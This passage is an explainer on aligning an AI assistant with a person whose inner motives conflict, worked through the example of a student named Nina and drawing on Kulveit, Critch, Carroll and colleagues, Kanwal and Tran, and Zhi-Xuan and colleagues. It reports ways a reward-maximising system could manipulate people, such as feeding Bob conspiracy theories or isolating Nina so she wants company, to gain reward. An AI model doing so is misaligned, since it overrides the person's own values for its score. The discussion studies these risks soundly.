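| No evenings for either | 3 thesis, 3 friends |
| 0 thesis, 4 friends, 2 wasted | 1 thesis, 5 friends |
| 4 thesis, 0 friends, 2 wasted | 5 thesis, 1 friends |

The second row is Nina's present routine, and the third might be her routine just before an exam. In both rows, the bargain divides only the two wasted evenings. Starting from her present routine seems unfair if she wants to change it, but starting from zero ignores how she lives now.

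The division of evenings also depends on how many subsystems there are. Suppose evenings with friends serve one subsystem for company and another for status, and all three subsystems start from zero. If t is the number of evenings for the thesis, the product is t × (6 − t)², which is highest when t is 2. Nina would spend one less evening on her thesis only because a neuroscientist had counted her social motives as two subsystems instead of one.

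If the parts have different beliefs, a settlement may not stay fair. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves parties with different beliefs and never passes up a plan that all of them would prefer. Over time, the machine must give more weight to whoever predicts events better. Suppose two subsystems start with equal weights, and on each of ten evenings one assigns a probability of 0.8 to what happens and the other assigns 0.6. The ratio of their weights is then (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1.

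Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, because a part could lose influence just for having a poor model of the world. Parts with simple values would also have an advantage, since they could use more of their computing power for prediction. Influence wouldn't shift this way if all the parts shared one world model, because they would make the same predictions.

It is also unclear why subsystems should be treated fairly. Harsanyi argued for giving people equal weights by imagining a decision-maker who has an equal chance of being any of them. This argument is difficult to apply to subsystems, because it is hard to imagine being a thirst circuit. And if Nina had a craving for cigarettes, she might reasonably want it to have no weight in her decisions. Demski's reply therefore leaves most of the difficulty unresolved, because it requires someone to first find a reasonable way to divide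 the utility.

### Preferences that an assistant can change

So far Nina's preferences have stayed the same while the assistant looked for a compromise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first time, the reward is −100 by his preferences at that point. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the reward is 100 each time after that. A system that maximises total reward therefore gains by showing him the theories three or more times.

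Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. They find that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Four of them could affect Nina as follows:

| Preferences that count | What the assistant might do |
| --- | --- |
| Those she has at each moment | Make her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Persuade her to be glad she gave up her degree |
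| Those she has at the start | Hold her to her plan after she has good reason to change it |
| All those she might come to have | Only what none of them ranks below doing nothing |

The last rule is a unanimity rule, which Carroll and colleagues combine with a requirement not to pass up improvements that all the preferences favour. Applied to Nina's two subsystems, it would let the assistant help her use the two wasted evenings. But if she already used all six, any change would leave one subsystem worse off, so the assistant could do nothing. Because the parts agree about a horrible death, the assistant could protect her from one, but that agreement wouldn't help it plan her week.

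Carroll and colleagues mainly consider a person whose preferences change over time, whereas in Kulveit's account the parts of a person disagree at the same time. The two problems overlap because an assistant can change Nina's preferences by changing which need is most pressing. For example, it could make her want company more by keeping her alone for a few days.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the unanimity rule is so conservative that it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own proposal addresses conflict within one person by dividing preferences into layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, and limiting how much the layers may disagree in total over time. They suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one measure of disagreement, which compares how likely each layer would be to choose each action.

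If one layer would have Nina work on 90% of evenings and another on 10%, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. If the assistant made her stop caring about her friends, both layers might have her work on 90% of evenings, and the divergence would fall to 0. So a limit on disagreement alone could reward the assistant for removing one side of the conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want people to endorse the results afterwards, and want limits on manipulation. Those limits would have to protect Nina's friendships, because someone who has stopped caring about her friends may well endorse having lost them.

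### A good assistant instead of a perfect compromise

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant that helps someone with many parts of life shouldn't aim at preferences. They accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For broader help, they suggest training AI systems to meet a standard of good assistance. A good assistant recognises that some choices are hard, helps the person make an informed decision, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It also lets the person's values change without manipulating them.

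For Nina, this could mean showing her how many weeks each plan would add to her degree and which friends she would see less, then helping with whichever plan she chose. The assistant wouldn't need to know how many subsystems she has, but it would still need a rule for Friday night, when she asks it to delete the study session she planned on Sunday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide collectively what good assistance requires.

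Such a standard may allow several acceptable outcomes. One reader of *The self-unalignment problem* thought this was fine, since many of the outcomes are good and people only need a process they trust. Kulveit answered that he was less worried about several outcomes than about starting a process nobody understands. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated for thousands of years, but not from a series of language models that each decided how to train the next.

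Kulveit also suggests helping people reduce the conflict between their own parts, because it seems safer to align AI systems with people who have less of it. Nina's assistant could begin with the two evenings she wastes. Both subsystems would gain if she spent one on her thesis and the other with Priya, and the assistant could suggest this without deciding how many evenings a degree is worth.
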